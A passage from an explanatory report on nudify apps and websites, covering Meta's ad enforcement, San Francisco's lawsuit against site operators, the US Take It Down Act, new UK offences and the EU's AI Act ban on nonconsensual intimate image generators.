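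After WIRED shared the network's domains, Meta acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising. It had already banned KeLing Technology Limited in 2025, when the company ignored a demand to stop. Bouchaud said the network placed its ads under false payer names, which would explain why banning one company achieved so little.

Some nudify advertising passes through agencies that Meta works with. The Next Web (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Tech Transparency Project linked 210 Facebook pages to GatherOne, a Chinese advertising partner of Meta, and found that 43 of them had run more than 7,600 nudify ads. GatherOne then said it would stop accepting new ads for nudify services.

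Katie Paul, who directs the watchdog group, argues that Meta could block these ads before they appear but would lose revenue. Meta says it takes "aggressive steps" against them and that criminals keep changing their methods. The published evidence doesn't establish Meta's motive. But changing methods can't explain the thousands of ads from sites and publishers Meta had already heard about. Similar ads were still appearing when WIRED finished its reporting.

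## What courts and lawmakers have done about nudify services

In the summer of 2024, a juvenile court in Spain sentenced 15 pupils to a year's probation over AI-generated nude images of girls at their school. Fortune (2024) reported that the tool used to make the images was still online. Courts can usually identify a classmate more easily than the owner of an anonymous website, but that August San Francisco set out to sue the owners of nudify websites.

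### San Francisco's lawsuit against the operators

David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the owners of 16 of the most-visited nudify websites on 15 August 2024. In *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024), his office called the case the first of its kind. The sites received more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). WIRED's login investigation came out later that month and also covered 16 sites, but the two lists may differ.

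Chiu alleges that the owners broke state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography, as well as California's Unfair Competition Law. He wants the court to close the sites, fine the owners and bar them from opening similar ones.

Victims have trouble bringing such a case themselves. Yvonne Meré, Chiu's chief deputy, told the Los Angeles Times that the images carry no marks linking them to the website that made them, so a victim may not know whom to sue. The city can sue over the service without tracing any particular image to it.

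Chiu's office still had to identify the owners. Fortune reported that the websites were based in Estonia, Serbia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere, and the office could not name some of the owners until it amended its complaint in March 2025. In the first settlement, that May, Briver LLC, which Chiu alleged had operated two of the sites, agreed to pay $100,000 and never again run a website that makes nonconsensual deepfake pornography. By then ten sites had gone offline or become unreachable from California, partly because some domain registrars had cooperated, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025).

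Progress had slowed by the following February, when Mantzarlis (2026) interviewed Chiu for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*. Two defendants had settled, and Chiu expected default judgments, which a court can give when a defendant fails to respond, against at least three more. His office was still trying to deliver the court papers to another. Eleven of the original websites had closed "at least in California", only one more than had closed eight months earlier.

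A site that closes in California may still serve customers elsewhere, and a default judgment may bring in no money if the owner keeps no assets in the United States. The $100,000 penalty is also small for an industry that Lakatos and Indicator estimated could make up to $36 million a year.

The Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reports that legal experts warned the litigation could prompt broader free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. Settlements and default judgments leave the First Amendment question open, because no defendant has argued it through to a ruling.

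### Pressure on app stores, payment companies and Meta

American officials have also pressed the companies that nudify operators depend on. In August 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 47 others wrote to search and payment companies, asking what they were doing to limit nonconsensual deepfake pornography and urging them to do more (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta to Companies*, 2025). In May 2026 a coalition of 55 civil society groups urged state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google, according to one of its members, the privacy group EPIC (2026).

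Chiu sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters that July. He demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, according to the technology site TechSpot. Developers mainly advertised the apps as face-swapping tools, but investigators found that they could also put a person's face on an explicit picture or generate a fake nude. Chiu accused Apple and Google of "aiding and abetting" illegal sales because they hosted the apps, processed the payments and kept a share.

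No court has yet ruled on that accusation. If Chiu sued, the companies would probably invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from much of the liability for material other people supply. A judge might then have to decide whether taking a cut of each sale goes beyond hosting someone else's app.

Burgess reported on the July letters for WIRED. The city's next demand, *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Chiu, 2026), went to Meta on 9 September and cited Burgess's article of 5 August. That article, based on research by the Tech Transparency Project, was about 53 ads on Meta's platforms that contained AI-generated child sexual abuse material or sexualised depictions of children.

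Meta had told WIRED that many of these ads predated its new detection technology. The watchdog group then found many more, bringing the total to 332, and confirmed that 182 of them promoted apps that could undress people or put them into sex videos. When the group reported 129 ads that were still running, Meta took at least a week to review them and replied that 73 did not break its rules.

Federal law requires an online service that learns of apparent child sexual exploitation to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Chiu questioned whether Meta had reported it, told the company to stop running such ads and asked for a written answer within 28 days. He reserved the right to take legal action but did not claim to have proved a violation. The letter shows that Burgess's reporting contributed to an official legal demand, although Chiu relied more on the watchdog's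 larger count and his own office's review of the ads.

In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind a network of nudify apps, in Hong Kong over nudify ads. It announced the suit in *Taking Action Against 'Nudify' Apps* (2025). Indicator reported that the network had placed thousands of ads on Meta's platforms over the previous year, and credited its own and others' reporting with pushing Meta to act. Meta said it had removed the company's ads before, and that the company kept trying to get around its ad review.

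Meta's suit seeks to stop Joy Timeline from advertising the apps on Meta's platforms, so a win would not shut down the apps themselves. The case did not deter other advertisers either. Indicator counted more than 11,000 nudify ads on Meta over a period that began eight months after the company sued.

### The Take It Down Act

The main US federal law, the Take It Down Act, deals with images after someone has made them. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The act criminalizes knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person online without that person's consent, and it explicitly covers realistic AI-generated images. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

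The Act also requires websites and apps that host users' posts to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Congress gave them until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for these requests. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements.

Neither part bans nudify tools. Someone who makes an image of an adult and keeps it has not published it, and a website that only returns a picture to the customer who ordered it may fall outside the platform rules. The Act would apply more easily to an operator that displays customers' images in a public gallery.

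Two weeks after the Act passed, Indicator found ten nudify services still on mainstream platforms. The platforms had failed to enforce their own policies, but this did not mean they were breaking the new law. The Act did not require them to remove the tools, and their duty to remove images had not yet begun.

### The British offences

England and Wales went further on 6 February 2026, when it became an offence to intentionally create a fake intimate image of another adult without consent, or to ask someone else to make one, according to the law firm Richard Nelson LLP. The request is a crime even if nobody produces the image. Parliament approved these offences in June 2025, but they took effect only after ministers issued separate regulations, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks changes in technology law.

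A ban on the tools followed on 29 June 2026, under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It is now an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "generator of purported intimate images", which can be a program, a file or an online service. A tool qualifies if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was made or supplied to create such images. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. If a company commits the offence, directors who agreed to it or knowingly allowed it are guilty too.

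Government ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that this offence targets the people and companies who design, supply and profit from the tools, rather than the users. It applies even to tools that people use to make consensual images. But a supplier has a defence if it can prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent anyone from using the tool without the pictured person's consent.

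The Act is more lenient towards hosting companies, which commit no offence by storing a customer's nudify tool if they did not know what it was and promptly remove it or block access after finding out. A host that does nothing after receiving convincing evidence from a journalist or researcher may lose this protection. The legal position of login and payment companies is less certain. They do not supply the image generator, so prosecutors would probably need another basis for a case against them.

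British prosecutors can charge UK nationals and UK companies under section 99 for what they do abroad, but foreign operators are harder to prosecute. Police may need records from hosts and payment companies in several countries just to identify an operator, and then another government's help to bring that person to trial. San Francisco's civil case suggests how slow this could be. Although the case required no arrest, the city had still not served one defendant 11 months after amending its complaint.

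Parliament also gave prosecutors more time to charge several lesser image-abuse offences, including sharing an intimate image without consent. They can now bring charges up to three years after the offence, if they do so within six months of having enough evidence. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a new duty for platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report, the same limit as in the United States.

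### The European Union's ban

The EU's ban, an amendment to its Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 2 December 2026. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, it covers systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. A separate provision bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

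The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that a developer breaks the rules by offering either a system intended to make nonconsensual intimate imagery or a general system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards against it. Suitable safeguards include filters, training a model to refuse such requests, and ways to detect and report abuse.

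Many ordinary face-swap apps could fail the second test, since most of those that Daffalla and colleagues tested had no effective filter. A British prosecutor might find it harder to win a case against the same apps. For example, a jury could decide that a reasonable person would not see an app sold for putting friends into film scenes as a tool for making intimate images.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. People can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudify apps from spreading. The Commission is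 accepting comments on guidelines for applying the ban until 8 January 2027.

The Commission asked its questions a month after WIRED reported on disguised apps in both stores and on Meta's platforms, but its announcement does not mention WIRED. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* explains that lawmakers added the ban after users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began producing sexualised images of real women and girls in late December 2025.

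### Should the law target suppliers?

The practical case for acting against suppliers is that there are fewer of them and they are easier to find. An operator can hide behind a shell company, but Apple, Google and Meta are publicly known companies with legal departments and much to lose. The registrars that helped San Francisco take down websites did so without a judgment against them. Chiu told Mantzarlis that technology companies "adjacent to and facilitating this trade" needed to do more, and acknowledged that his own powers were limited.

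Operators can move to other suppliers, as they did after login companies, app stores and Telegram removed them. A legal duty could make moving harder if it applied to every large supplier, because an operator dropped by one host or payment company could not simply switch to a competitor under the same law. It would have less effect on suppliers in countries without such a law.

The other difficulty is that many tools that can make these images also have lawful uses, though this hardly applies to a website that promises to undress any woman in a photo. In February 2026 a group of internet safety organisations called for a complete ban on such services, saying that "this functionality serves no good purpose." But banning every program that can produce a nude could also affect medical imaging, art and general photo editors. The European Union deals with this by exempting material made with the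 person's explicit consent and allowing general tools that have adequate safeguards. Virtual try-on apps that do not expose intimate parts are also lawful.

Safeguards are easiest to require when the developer runs the image generator on its own servers, where it can filter requests and close accounts. They are harder to require for freely downloadable models, because the original developer can't recall the copies or see how people use them. Chiu's office says that people have retrained such models on pornography and child sexual abuse material to produce nude images of real people. Under the EU's rules, what a developer must do about misuse depends partly on how it released its system. The authorities can still prosecute or fine a person who removes the filters and opens a new nudify site, but they would first have to find that person.
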